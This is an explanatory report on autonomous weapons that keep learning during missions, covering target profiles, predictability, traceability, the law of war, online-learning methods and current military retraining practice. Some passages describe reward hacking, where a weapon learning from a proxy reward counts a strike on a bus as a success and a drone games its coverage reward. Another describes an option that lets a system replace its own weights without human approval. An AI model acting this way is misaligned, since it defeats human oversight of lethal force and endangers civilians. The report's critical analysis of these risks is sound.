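# Weapons that learn in operation: predictability, traceability and human control in target selection

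## How weapons select targets, and three ways their behaviour can be set

An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Landmines fit this definition, as do the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship and some drones that circle over an area until they find a radar to crash into. Most such weapons follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. Newer designs can use machine learning, in which a computer derives its behaviour from examples instead of written instructions, and engineers normally end the learning before the system goes into use. A weapon could also go on learning while in use. It would then keep changing after its makers had tested it, lawyers had approved it and its operators had been told what to expect. Engineers, lawyers and states disagree about whether anyone could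 foresee, explain and control what such a weapon attacks.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes autonomous weapons as those in which, after activation, information from sensors triggers the use of force on the basis of a generalised "target profile". This description appears in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, and several states share it. A weapon can fit the description without using artificial intelligence. Some governments have defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), recorded a British definition that covered only systems able to understand higher-level intent, which would exclude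 every weapon named above.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose an army wants to destroy the radar of an air-defence battery and launches a loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone that can circle while it searches. In the detection step, the sensor picks up a signal and the software separates it from the background. The software then classifies the signal as a radar or something else, and perhaps as a particular type of radar. Selection follows, because several objects may fit and some may lie outside the permitted area. The munition engages by diving at the selected object and detonating. Afterwards, somebody has to assess whether the strike destroyed the radar, whether the object was a radar at all, and what else the blast hit.

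In autonomous mode, the munition carries out every step from detection to engagement on its own. Before launch, people decide on the attack, choose the weapon and set the mission parameters, such as the type of target, the search area and the time limit. An operator may also be able to watch and intervene, and the ICRC reports that this is possible with almost all autonomous weapons now in use, but the munition does not need anyone's approval to strike. The definition does not include assessment, and a munition that destroys itself in the strike cannot carry it out, so another sensor or people must do it, if anyone does. This matters for learning because a system can correct a wrong classification only if it receives information about the error.

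Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who or what selects its target. According to SIPRI, the Meteor air-to-air missile works out the quickest and most energy-efficient route to its target and tracks it until it can attack, but people choose that target beforehand. The ICRC's definition excludes such a missile because autonomy in navigation or in locking on to a chosen target is not enough. The person who fires a Meteor knows the specific target, whereas the person who launches the loitering munition knows only what kind of object it is meant to hit, in what area and during what period.

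A target profile takes the place of a person's choice of a specific target. In *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, Moyes (2019) defines it as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. For a mine, the condition is a weight on the pressure plate. For an air-defence gun, it may be a range of speeds combined with a trajectory, and for a weapon that attacks vehicles, a shape or a heat signature. Article 36, the British weapons-scrutiny organisation that Moyes runs, describes profiles as simplifications of reality in its podcast episode *Target profiles and labels*. Because they are simplifications, profiles can exclude lawful targets or include civilian objects. For example, a military radar that has stopped transmitting remains a lawful target but no longer matches the profile of a munition that homes on radar signals, while a civilian transmitter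 with a similar enough signal would match it.

### What fixes the behaviour, and when

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) complains that policymakers and machine-learning researchers draw no clear line between conventional autonomous weapons and AI-powered ones, and that treaties draw none at all. Even a clear line between those two groups would leave out a distinction that matters here. It helps to write a weapon's response as

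$$y = f(x;\theta)$$

where $x$ is the sensor data, $y$ the output (attack or do not attack), and $\theta$ the stored values that determine how the software gets from one to the other. In a simple system $\theta$ might be a list of radio frequencies. In a neural network, a kind of model that machine learning produces, it can be millions of numbers. What separates the systems below is where $\theta$ comes from and whether it stays put.

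In a rule-based system, people write the rule for selecting targets. Israel Aerospace Industries, or IAI (2025), advertises its HARPY loitering munition as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars. Some loitering weapons identify targets by comparing the signals they receive with a pre-programmed radio-frequency signature, as the ICRC explained in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). A simplified rule might be to attack if the signal's frequency and pulse rate match an entry on a list and its source lies inside the mission area. Engineers set the rule at the design stage, and whoever compiles the list sets the remaining details before launch. SIPRI found that existing homing systems could not learn new signals once deployed, so they would not attack a new type of enemy radar until somebody added its signal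 to the list.

The instructions in rule-based software stay as people wrote them, but the software can still compare the likely consequences of several actions and cope with situations that its designers did not foresee. It can even choose at random between options, although SIPRI notes that engineers rarely permit this where a failure could kill.

If the munition has a camera, it can look for the radar vehicle even when the transmitter is off. Nobody can write a satisfactory rule for how such a vehicle looks from every angle, in mud, or half behind a barn. Developers instead collect a large number of images, label each one ("radar vehicle", "lorry", "bus") and run a training procedure that adjusts $\theta$ until the outputs mostly agree with the labels. They then stop adjusting $\theta$, and the result is a frozen model. People choose the images, the labels and the procedure. They also choose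 the score above which the munition attacks, since a classifier usually returns something like "94% radar vehicle" rather than a plain yes. The rest of the model's behaviour is determined by the data and fixed by the end of training, so the same image should produce the same score on the first day of use and on the hundredth.

The ICRC observed in 2019 that most civilian applications kept training and use separate in this way because combining them led to more errors and failures. A model can be frozen however it was trained. Reinforcement learning, in which a system finds a strategy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, also produces a frozen model if the learning stops before deployment. A classifier that developers retrain every month on footage from the front and load back into the weapon is likewise frozen during each mission. It changes only between missions, when people decide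 to update it, and they can test each version before using it.

A classifier learns in operation if its training procedure keeps running during the mission. It starts from the same $\theta$, but the software continues to adjust those numbers in response to what the camera records, under rules that vary a good deal. Suppose that enemy crews start to hide their radars under a new kind of netting. A frozen classifier would probably miss more of them, whereas a learning one might come to recognise the covered vehicles, which is the reason to use it. But it might also come to treat the netting itself as the sign of a radar, and then a market stall under similar netting would fit the target profile. The developers set the starting point and the procedure for change, but everything after that depends on what the weapon encounters, some of which the enemy can arrange. The behaviour is never final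 unless somebody stops the learning. Two initially identical copies that search different valleys may classify the same image differently within a day.

The ICRC calls learning in operation "online learning". Its civilian example is a Microsoft chatbot that kept learning from its users in 2016 and was soon expressing extremist views.

People use "adaptive" both for systems that learn and for systems that merely respond, which causes some confusion. A munition that changes course around an obstacle is applying the same $\theta$ to a new $x$, which rule-based and frozen systems ordinarily do without learning.

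### Predictable, reliable, traceable

Reliability is how consistently a system performs its task as intended, and a failure rate can express it. Predictability is how well people can say in advance what the system will do in given circumstances. The ICRC distinguishes a narrow sense of predictability, knowing the process by which the system works, from a broad sense, knowing what will result from using it. Its example is the anti-personnel mine. A good mine is reliable because it goes off whenever enough weight presses on it. It is predictable in the narrow sense because people know that weight sets it off, but not in the broad sense, because the soldier who lays it cannot say who will step on it or when. Anti-radar loitering weapons are unpredictable in the same way, because the user does not know which radar the weapon will strike or whether civilians will be nearby.

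An image classifier's good average can also hide bad cases. Suppose a classifier labels 980 of 1,000 test images correctly, and all 20 errors come from the only 20 images with snow on the ground. Its measured reliability is 98%, but over a snow-covered valley it may be wrong nearly every time, and an operator who has heard only the 98% figure cannot know this. Conversely, engineers may perfectly understand a fuse that fails one time in five.

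Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards which data, model version and human decisions led to an action. According to *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, users must be able to predict a weapon's effects in order to judge an attack before it happens, and to explain those effects later if anyone is to answer for them. A mine meets only the second need, because investigators can easily work out why it exploded but nobody could have known beforehand who the victim would be.

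Even a full record does not amount to an explanation. A log might show that version 4 of a frozen classifier scored a bus at 94%, under settings that a named officer approved, without showing why the bus scored so high. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2020) sets the more demanding standard that AI should do what people expect of it, and for reasons they can understand.

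### Where the uncertainty comes from

Users of any autonomous weapon cannot be sure what it will encounter, even if they fully understand its software, because the uncertainty lies in the surroundings. Limiting the mission reduces this uncertainty. Older air-defence guns have caused less concern partly because, as Kayser and Pletsch point out, they stay in one place with their operators beside them and fire at a simple class of objects. A munition that roams over a large area for hours is far less reassuring in these respects.

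Machine learning creates uncertainty about the function itself, even after developers have frozen it, because people cannot read a rule from the numbers in a neural network. In an outline for regulation, also from 2019, Moyes warns of target profiles built by machine learning in such a way that commanders do not know which characteristics actually trigger force. SIPRI cites research in which vision software relabelled a lion as a library after a change to the photograph too small for the human eye to notice. The features the software used were therefore not what a person means by "lion". It is debatable how much of this opacity is unavoidable. Kayser and Pletsch report the view of the researchers Rudin and Radin that models people can interpret are sometimes as accurate as those they cannot. Developers can also test an opaque function that stays fixed, and today's results remain evidence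 about how it will behave next month, so far as the test images resemble the battlefield.

Learning in operation removes that assurance, because the function that developers tested may not be the one in use when the weapon fires. The ICRC's position paper gives functioning that changes after activation as an example of a weapon working in opaque ways. But change and opacity can occur separately. Suppose a system adjusts only one number from experience, the score above which it attacks. Anyone can read that number and understand what it does, so nothing about it is opaque. The officer who launches the weapon still cannot say what the number will be later that day. Software that explains a network's outputs might make a frozen model much easier to use responsibly, but it would do almost nothing to help this officer predict the number.

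Learning in operation also makes the uncertainty about surroundings worse. An unexpected object poses a risk with a frozen weapon only during that encounter, but it can change what a learning weapon treats as a target from then on.

### The legal duties

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, places its duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage they anticipate. Precautions in attack require them, among other things, to do what is feasible to verify the target and minimise civilian harm. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, examines what verification requires when a machine selects the target.

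The ICRC says that the people who use a weapon, not the weapon itself, must comply with these rules. Since no one has to intervene between activation and strike, it concludes that commanders must assess, when they activate the weapon, every strike it might carry out across the whole area and for as long as it remains active. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack begins at activation or only when the system selects a particular person or object. On the ICRC's view, a commander who activates a learning weapon must judge in advance both what it may meet and what it may by then have learned to attack. The ICRC also wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

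## How a system changes itself during use

To judge what a weapon may learn, a commander needs some idea of how it learns. Most methods repeat the same short loop. In the classifier that looks for radar vehicles, the camera delivers an image (the observation) and the model turns it into a score (the output). The software then obtains some measure of how good the score was (the feedback signal) and uses it to adjust the model (the update). The next image goes through the adjusted model. A frozen model also turns images into scores, but without the feedback and update steps.

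### The update rule

The basic rule for the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

or, in words, new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss. The loss $L$ is a number that is large when the output disagrees with the feedback signal and small when they agree. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. The minus sign moves every parameter the other way, so the loss should fall. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With a high rate the model adapts within a few images, but a few misleading images can also do real damage.

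Nothing in the rule refers to the truth. It reduces disagreement with whatever signal the designers supply.

Even a true signal can teach the wrong lesson, as a toy classifier shows. Suppose it has two adjustable weights (the engineers' word for a network's parameters). One applies to how far an object's outline resembles a radar vehicle, from 0 to 1, and the other to netting, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The classifier computes

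$$z = \theta_1 \cdot \text{outline} + \theta_2 \cdot \text{netting} - 2, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and starts with $\theta_1 = 4$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, so netting has no influence. A radar vehicle under netting, with an outline value of 0.85, scores 80%. A market stall under netting, with an outline value of 0.3, scores 31%. With the usual loss for classifiers, the rule changes each weight by $\eta \times (\text{label} - \text{score}) \times \text{feature}$, where the label is 1 for a radar vehicle and 0 for anything else. If $\eta$ is 0.5 and the vehicle receives the correct label, the netting weight rises from 0 to about 0.1. After eleven such sightings the vehicle scores 93%, and the stall scores 51%.

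Every label in that sequence was correct. The stall's score rose because netting had appeared only on radar vehicles. If the classifier instead supplies its own labels, counting anything it scores above 50% as a radar vehicle, the order of the twelve images determines whether the stall ends above or below that threshold. If the stall comes before the eleven vehicles, the classifier labels it correctly, the netting weight drops below zero, and the stall's final score is 49%. If the stall comes last, the classifier labels it a radar vehicle, and the stall's final score is 58%.

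### Where the feedback comes from

In some tasks, the correct answer becomes available without anyone supplying it. A traffic forecast, for example, can soon be compared with the actual traffic. *Learning with Calibration* (2025) uses such past results to correct a forecasting model while it runs. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) sorts tasks by whether the correct label arrives immediately, late or never.

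In combat, people can mostly check a weapon's choice of target only late or never. The object may lie burnt out behind enemy lines where nobody can inspect it, and if the weapon passed over an object, nobody may have a reason to check it. The same problem arises outside target selection. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, a 2023 paper by Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, describes a prototype meant eventually to help track what moves on the decks of aircraft carriers. According to the paper, nobody can directly measure the prototype's accuracy on live data, so it uses measures of its own confidence as a stand-in.

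**Self-labelling.** The cheapest substitute for a true label is the model's own output. In the Navy prototype, images that the system has labelled with confidence go into the data for retraining. Many recent methods use two copies of a model, a teacher and a student. Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, set out a typical version. The teacher scores an image, the student scores an altered copy of it, and the update rule moves the student towards the teacher's answer. The teacher then moves a little towards the student:

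$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\phi + (1-\alpha)\theta$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the teacher's parameters and $\theta$ for the student's. If $\alpha$ is 0.999, the teacher's parameters move a thousandth of the way toward the student's at each step, which reduces the effect of any single mistake. But both copies still learn from the model's own predictions, so if the teacher makes the same mistake consistently, the student learns it.

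Self-labels are also least trustworthy when the system most needs them. The usual reason for adapting is distribution shift, when incoming data differ from the training data, and *EviATTA* (2026), a paper on medical images, notes that a model's confidence and labels become unreliable under such shift. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found a similar problem in language models, the software behind chatbots, that trained on their own answers to mathematics problems. The training increasingly rewarded agreement among a model's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Labels from a fixed earlier version of the model kept the training much steadier than continually refreshed labels did, with comparable performance.

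**Proxy reward.** A system can instead learn from something measurable that usually accompanies success. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes the true objective as $r^*$ and the measurable proxy as $\tilde r$. The proxy is faulty whenever it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. For a system that attacks radars, $r^*$ might be "destroyed an enemy radar and harmed nothing else", while $\tilde r$ might be "the signal stopped". The signal also stops if the weapon hits a bus near the radar and the crew switch off their transmitter in response. A system that learned from $\tilde r$ would count that strike as a success.

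The gap between the proxy reward and actual results can be hard to notice because the two tend to improve together at first. It opens as the system gets better at earning the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns its reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low.

**Delayed human correction.** People can supply true labels later, for instance when analysts review strike footage. *DT-GOL* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when each label arrives a fixed number of steps late. In its illustration, the delay is 500 steps and conditions change at step 5,000, so until step 5,500 every label that arrives describes the old conditions, and the model keeps learning them. The paper calls this the "blind adaptation zone". If an enemy moves its netting from radars to supply lorries, labels from before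 the move, though accurate, will keep teaching the model to associate netting with radars. The paper proposes updating one learner only on confirmed labels while a second, temporary learner adapts on guesses.

Human correction is incomplete as well as delayed. Analysts can correct only what they see, and they will probably see far more of the objects that a weapon attacked than of those it did not attack. The weapon may therefore learn a good deal from their corrections about false alarms but very little about missed targets. Still, human correction is the only one of the three signals that includes a judgement from outside the system about what the object was.

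### Updating the weights

In a supervised online update, a model learns from a person's label as soon as it arrives. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rimawi, 2025) uses this method with an industrial robot that classifies objects. The robot estimates a probability for each class and acts alone if the highest estimate reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, it requests a label from the person beside it, and the model updates on that single example. This saves the person's time, but the robot never requests a label for an object that it misclassifies with an estimate at or above the threshold. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) treats the choice of when to request a label as a budgeting problem, because labelling takes effort. A munition out of radio contact cannot request any labels.

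Test-time adaptation does without labels. It adjusts a trained model to unlabelled data as they come in, usually by making the model more certain. The loss is the entropy of the scores,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is high when the model wavers and low when it is sure: a 60–40 split between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, a 95–5 split only 0.20. Reducing it pushes a wavering score towards whichever class is already ahead. *WISE-ATTA* gives the reasoning behind this: many shifts in the data make a model less confident without changing its answer. When the answer has changed too, the same step makes the model surer of a mistake.

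On common benchmarks the method works fairly well. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested a classifier of small photographs on images degraded in 15 ways, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. They compared the unadapted model with TENT, a widely used method that reduces entropy by adjusting only a small set of scaling and shifting parameters. TENT raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points across the 75 conditions, and from 56% to 81% at the worst severity. But each of the three methods they tried did worse than the unadapted model in six or seven conditions. These were mostly mild conditions, such as slight fog, in which the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate, so adapting when there is no need can reduce accuracy.

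None of those methods broke down over a long run of images. But a drone that spends its day over one supply road records some kinds of object far more often than others. Amar and Lindenbaum tested a similar imbalance, using a stream in which 50 of 1,000 classes supplied about 84% of the images at any time. With fast updating, their self-labelling baseline collapsed in two of three runs.

Reinforcement learning can also go on during use, with the reward for each action as its feedback signal. Q-learning, the variant that Rimawi uses, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how good it is to take action $a$ in situation $s$, and corrects the estimate after each attempt:

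$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The bracket compares the old estimate with the reward $r$ just received plus the value of the best action $a'$ in the new situation $s'$. The factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count.

Anti-jamming radars are a military use of this idea, though they do not select targets. *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments* (2025) gives its radar a reward of 30 when nothing interferes, a measure of signal quality when noise partly interferes, and −100 for the worst jamming. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) uses a related online method, in which a radar with no prior information about a jammer learns which frequencies to choose from its encounters with it.

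Frequency selection suits trial and error because the radar gets its feedback at once, it can try again, and a bad choice may waste little more than a few pulses. Target selection has none of these advantages. The weapon would have to attack a new kind of object to discover by trial whether it earns the reward, and a munition that destroys itself in the strike could not use the result. The learning would have to take place in a launcher, a reusable drone or a network that remains after the munition is gone.

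### Updates shared across a group

Several machines can pool what they learn. One way is for each to send in the change it would make to its parameters, after which a central computer averages the changes and sends the result to all of them:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta\theta_i$$

where $N$ is the number of machines and $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change from machine $i$. The machines can also share the images themselves, or written notes. With pooling, twenty drones that have each seen one netted vehicle can learn as much as one drone that has seen twenty. Averaging also dilutes an error that only one machine makes. If all twenty make the same mistake, however, or if the group adopts each machine's lessons without averaging, the error reaches everyone.

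When drones share what they learn, a drone's behaviour no longer depends only on its own experience. A drone that has spent the morning in a hangar may take off with a changed target profile because of something other drones encountered elsewhere. If jamming cuts some of them off, the group ends up with different versions of the profile.

### Learning without changing the weights

A system can also learn without any change to its model's parameters. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines learning as an update, based on experience, to a learner's parameters $\theta_n$, to a persistent state $s_n$ outside them, or to both. The state can be a file of notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that such a memory can enable continual learning without changes to the base model.

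In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested a language model agent that learns during use. All three work for The Memory Company, whose memory system they used. The agent, which could use tools and search about 700 documents of bank policy, handled requests from simulated bank customers, with 97 tasks and four attempts at each. After each conversation it received feedback and wrote down one short rule of the form "when this, then that", which it could look up later. When the feedback was only whether the agent had succeeded, the success rate of Mistral Large rose to 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory. When the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times that of the agent without memory. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, went from about 25% to 40% with corrections. The feedback in this benchmark was always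 correct, which it would not be on a battlefield.

An agent that received only the information that it had failed could record only what to avoid. A weapon system that receives only the information that its strike was a mistake has the same limitation. It may learn to avoid that road or that hour of the day, when the actual error was mistaking a field kitchen for a radar.

Memory also lets agents share what they learn. In Tablan and colleagues' system, every agent connected to the same store can use its rules, even if the agents run on different models. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it used notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had accumulated, and Sonnet's rose by 7 points when it used Mistral's. Notes can also be applied to tasks they do not fit. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a rule that a programming agent learned from one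 kind of software fault can enter its instructions for quite different faults through a common memory.

People can read such rules, unlike a network's weights. But in a weapon, a note such as "vehicles under netting near the ridge are radars" could widen the target profile as effectively as any weight update. An inspector who compared the model file with the approved version would miss the change, because the two would be identical.

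### Which changes count as learning

Many weapons already change their internal state as they operate. A tracker following a chosen lorry has to update its stored picture as the lorry turns, moves into shade or disappears behind a tree. Its output is $y = f(x, s; \theta)$, where $x$ is the current image, the state $s$ changes from frame to frame, and the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes a wider class of such systems, recurrent models, whose output depends on an internal state as well as on the input. The same image can produce different outputs at different times, even though the weights have not changed.

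A change in weights is a poor test of whether a system learns. The test would wrongly count as learning systems some trackers that retrain a small classifier from frame to frame to tell their one object from its background. It would also miss an agent that writes new targeting rules into its memory, or a weapon that adjusts only the score above which it attacks.

A change should count as learning in operation if the system keeps something from one encounter and this changes how it treats other objects later. This test divides the common cases as follows.

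| Change during use | Do the model's weights change? | Does it affect how the system treats other objects later? |
|---|---|---|
| A tracker refreshes its picture of one chosen object | Usually not | No |
| A tracker retrains a small classifier for one object, then discards it | Yes | No |
| A model adapts to one input, then resets | Briefly | No |
| Test-time adaptation without a reset | Yes | Yes |
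| The system moves its own attack threshold | No | Yes |
| An agent writes rules into a lasting memory | No | Yes |

The third row corresponds to what *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (2026) calls "adapt-and-reset", in which a language model takes a few update steps for a single prompt and then discards the updates.

Some systems are hard to classify under the test above. One method that Guha Majumdar and Saha tested takes no gradient steps. It only recalculates, for each batch of images, the averages that the network uses to put its internal signals on a common scale. This alone raised accuracy by 12.2 points, nearly as much as TENT. The method is not learning by the test above, because nothing lasts beyond the batch, but the score of each image still depends on the other images in its batch. Recurrent models are even harder to classify. Fernández Llorca and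 colleagues discuss them together with frozen systems. But if a recurrent model's internal state persists through a whole mission, the inputs it received in the first hour can affect what it selects in the fifth, which is learning by the same test.

The test also does not distinguish safe changes from dangerous ones. A tracker can switch from the lorry to a car passing close by, and the weapon will then hit the car. This is a serious failure, but people chose the original target. The error affects only that engagement and does not make the weapon more likely to select cars on its next mission.

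A rule's wording determines which weapons it covers. A ban on weapons that "adapt" would cover ordinary trackers, while a ban on changes to a model's parameters would still allow memory-based agents to rewrite their own target profiles. A rule also has to specify which function it covers, because a radar that learns to avoid jamming changes what a weapon can detect but not what it may attack.

Whether a system changes itself or people change it can depend on a setting. In the Navy prototype, newly trained weights are held in an active set and can replace the reserve set once they meet performance standards and a human supervisor approves. The designers included an option to turn off the approval requirement, which lets the system replace the reserve weights itself with the rest of the software unchanged.

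## What armed forces use now, and why they want faster learning

Armed forces already use combat footage and flight data to update the models in drones and aircraft. In the programmes they have described publicly, engineers on the ground label new recordings, retrain the model, test it and load it between missions. As far as published accounts show, the model does not change during flight.

### Ukraine's retraining cycle

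Ukraine's Ministry of Defence runs Avengers Labs, a platform where companies train target-recognition models on recordings from the war. It holds 5 million labelled still images, according to the ministry's August 2026 announcement, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most of the images come from DELTA, the battle-management system that collects the army's drone video, and they show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. The collection grows daily, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*.

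UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ* summarises a November 2026 New York Times report on how companies use war footage to train drones. A company first decides what its drone should destroy and picks thousands or tens of thousands of images of that kind of target. It then trains its model in a sealed computing environment, where it has no direct access to the footage. Engineers count the false alarms and missed targets, and once the model performs well enough, they can load it into the drone's fire-control computer. The database category "tanks" then appears on the weapon's menu. A soldier selects it and launches the drone, which searches for a tank on its own.

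It is much less clear who approves a new version. The ministry vets companies before admitting them and rejects those with Russian owners or under sanctions, but its announcement names nobody who must approve a retrained model before a unit uses it. Manufacturers can test new products with military experts at a state range, which ran more than 550 tests in its first year, but UNITED24 Media mentions no rule requiring every retrained model to be tested there. Ukraine leaves foreign companies' legal compliance to their own governments. Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026), another summary of the New York Times report, notes that the licence agreements contain no separate human-rights terms.

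Figures for the length of the cycle are scarce too. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper based on dozens of interviews and published by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives one for Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to train the model, then updates all the stations remotely. Zvook only detects threats, so that week is at best a rough guide to how quickly engineers could change a weapon's model.

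Ukrainian companies try to shorten the cycle by using small models, which run on cheap chips and need only small datasets. But a drone developer who goes by Walrus says in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that labelling and cleaning data are among the slowest and most expensive parts of the work. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the ministry also delays releasing data, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. A newly trained model may therefore already be somewhat out of date.

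Official statements conflict on what the drones may do alone. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, says that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. The drone can then lock on and continue even if jamming cuts its link to the operator. A drone used this way resembles the Meteor missile, because a person has chosen the specific target. But the ministry's August announcement describes a second common use, in which a drone enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, a spokesperson for Brave1, the government's defence-innovation platform, said that a human always authorises strikes. These statements are compatible only if launching a drone to search an area counts as authorising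 the strike.

UNIAN reports that most AI-equipped drones still need a pilot to confirm the target, but that both Russia and Ukraine have used a small number of fully autonomous attack drones. In July, one of the Russian drones killed three people in a southern Ukrainian city, according to Головне в Україні's *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п’яти мільйонів бойових відео*.

Russia is building a similar training system. The state-owned outlet Sputnik reports in *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) that the country's defence ministry has given more than 40 organisations access to combat data. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that companies selling to both civilian and military customers do best, partly because they can continuously retrain their models on data from both markets. This describes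 retraining by developers and does not imply that a drone retrains itself in flight.

### Air combat in Sweden and the United States

In three flights over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the aircraft maker Saab and the defence company Helsing let an AI agent called Centaur fly a Gripen E fighter. A safety pilot was on board, and a second Gripen acted as the opponent. Airframer, a trade publication, reports that Centaur took full control of the aircraft but only cued the pilot to fire. Helsing (2025) describes the training method as self-play reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by competing against versions of itself.

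On the third flight, the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and switched off the data from command and control, to test how well Centaur, an already trained agent, handled new situations. The learning came after the flight. According to ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025), the team planned to analyse the flight data, continue training the agent and fly again later in the year. Sweden's defence procurement agency paid for the project. In their accounts, the companies do not say who cleared each new version to fly, or how long a round of retraining took.

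In an earlier American programme, engineers testing AI pilots on the X-62A, a modified F-16, could update an agent on the ground from flight data and fly it again within hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Edwards Air Force Base says they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The engineers credited this speed to the aircraft's safety trip system, which can disengage the agent if it exceeds set limits. That protection works for flying because a pilot can then take control, but an air force could not simply apply the same schedule to target selection, because a strike on the wrong vehicle cannot be undone.

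### Has anyone fielded a weapon that learns during a mission?

None of these accounts confirms a weapon in service that changes its own target profile during a mission. The CSIS paper on Ukraine comes closest, saying that machine learning allows a system to learn from each operation and refine its responses over time, using methods that include reinforcement learning. This could mean that the drone changes itself, or that engineers retrain it after it returns. The same paper says that AI on Ukrainian drones still does little more than basic recognition and tracking.

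ZIR, a current product described in the paper, is a camera and computer about the size of a bar of soap that fits many kinds of drone. Its maker trained the model before delivery to distinguish infantry, tanks and artillery as well as civilian cars and minivans. ZIR locks on to targets from 1 km away. The company wants a future version to search a zone and attack without any communication, though even that version could use a frozen model.

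Such weapons could exist even though no case has been confirmed. Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software to stop Russia copying it, and an observer of a strike could not tell whether the drone's model had changed since take-off. Still, practical constraints suggest that such weapons are rare. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) observes that machine learning is easier to put into drones when the task is predictable and needs little processing power or memory. Training a network usually needs considerably more of both than running it does.

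### The military case

In June 2026, photographs showed Russian supply trucks painted with black-and-white stripes and swirling patterns. People can easily see such trucks, but the paint is probably meant to confuse Ukrainian drone software. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the training images. Engineers can retrain the classifier, but the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* quotes his estimate that this would take thousands of images of the new paint. The Russians could then change the pattern again.

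The faster engineers can update a model, the less time it spends out of date. Suppose the enemy repaints its trucks every three weeks, and engineers need two weeks to collect images, retrain the model and reload the drones. The model is out of date for two weeks out of every three. If the cycle took one day, it would be out of date for only one day in 21. If it took longer than three weeks, the model would never catch up. Paint is only one of the things that change. According to CSIS, both armies use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and advanced camouflage, while fog, snow and darkness make the sensors less effective.

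Jamming makes the problem worse, because an update that is ready at the base cannot reach a drone without a working link. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms* reports that Max Makarchuk, Brave1's head of AI, expects pilots at the front to soon lose the connection to their drones altogether. A weapon that stays out for days without a link could adapt only by learning on board. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) argued in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that models which take days to train on huge datasets could not keep up with opponents who constantly adapt to each other. They proposed systems that adapt continuously to their users' needs.

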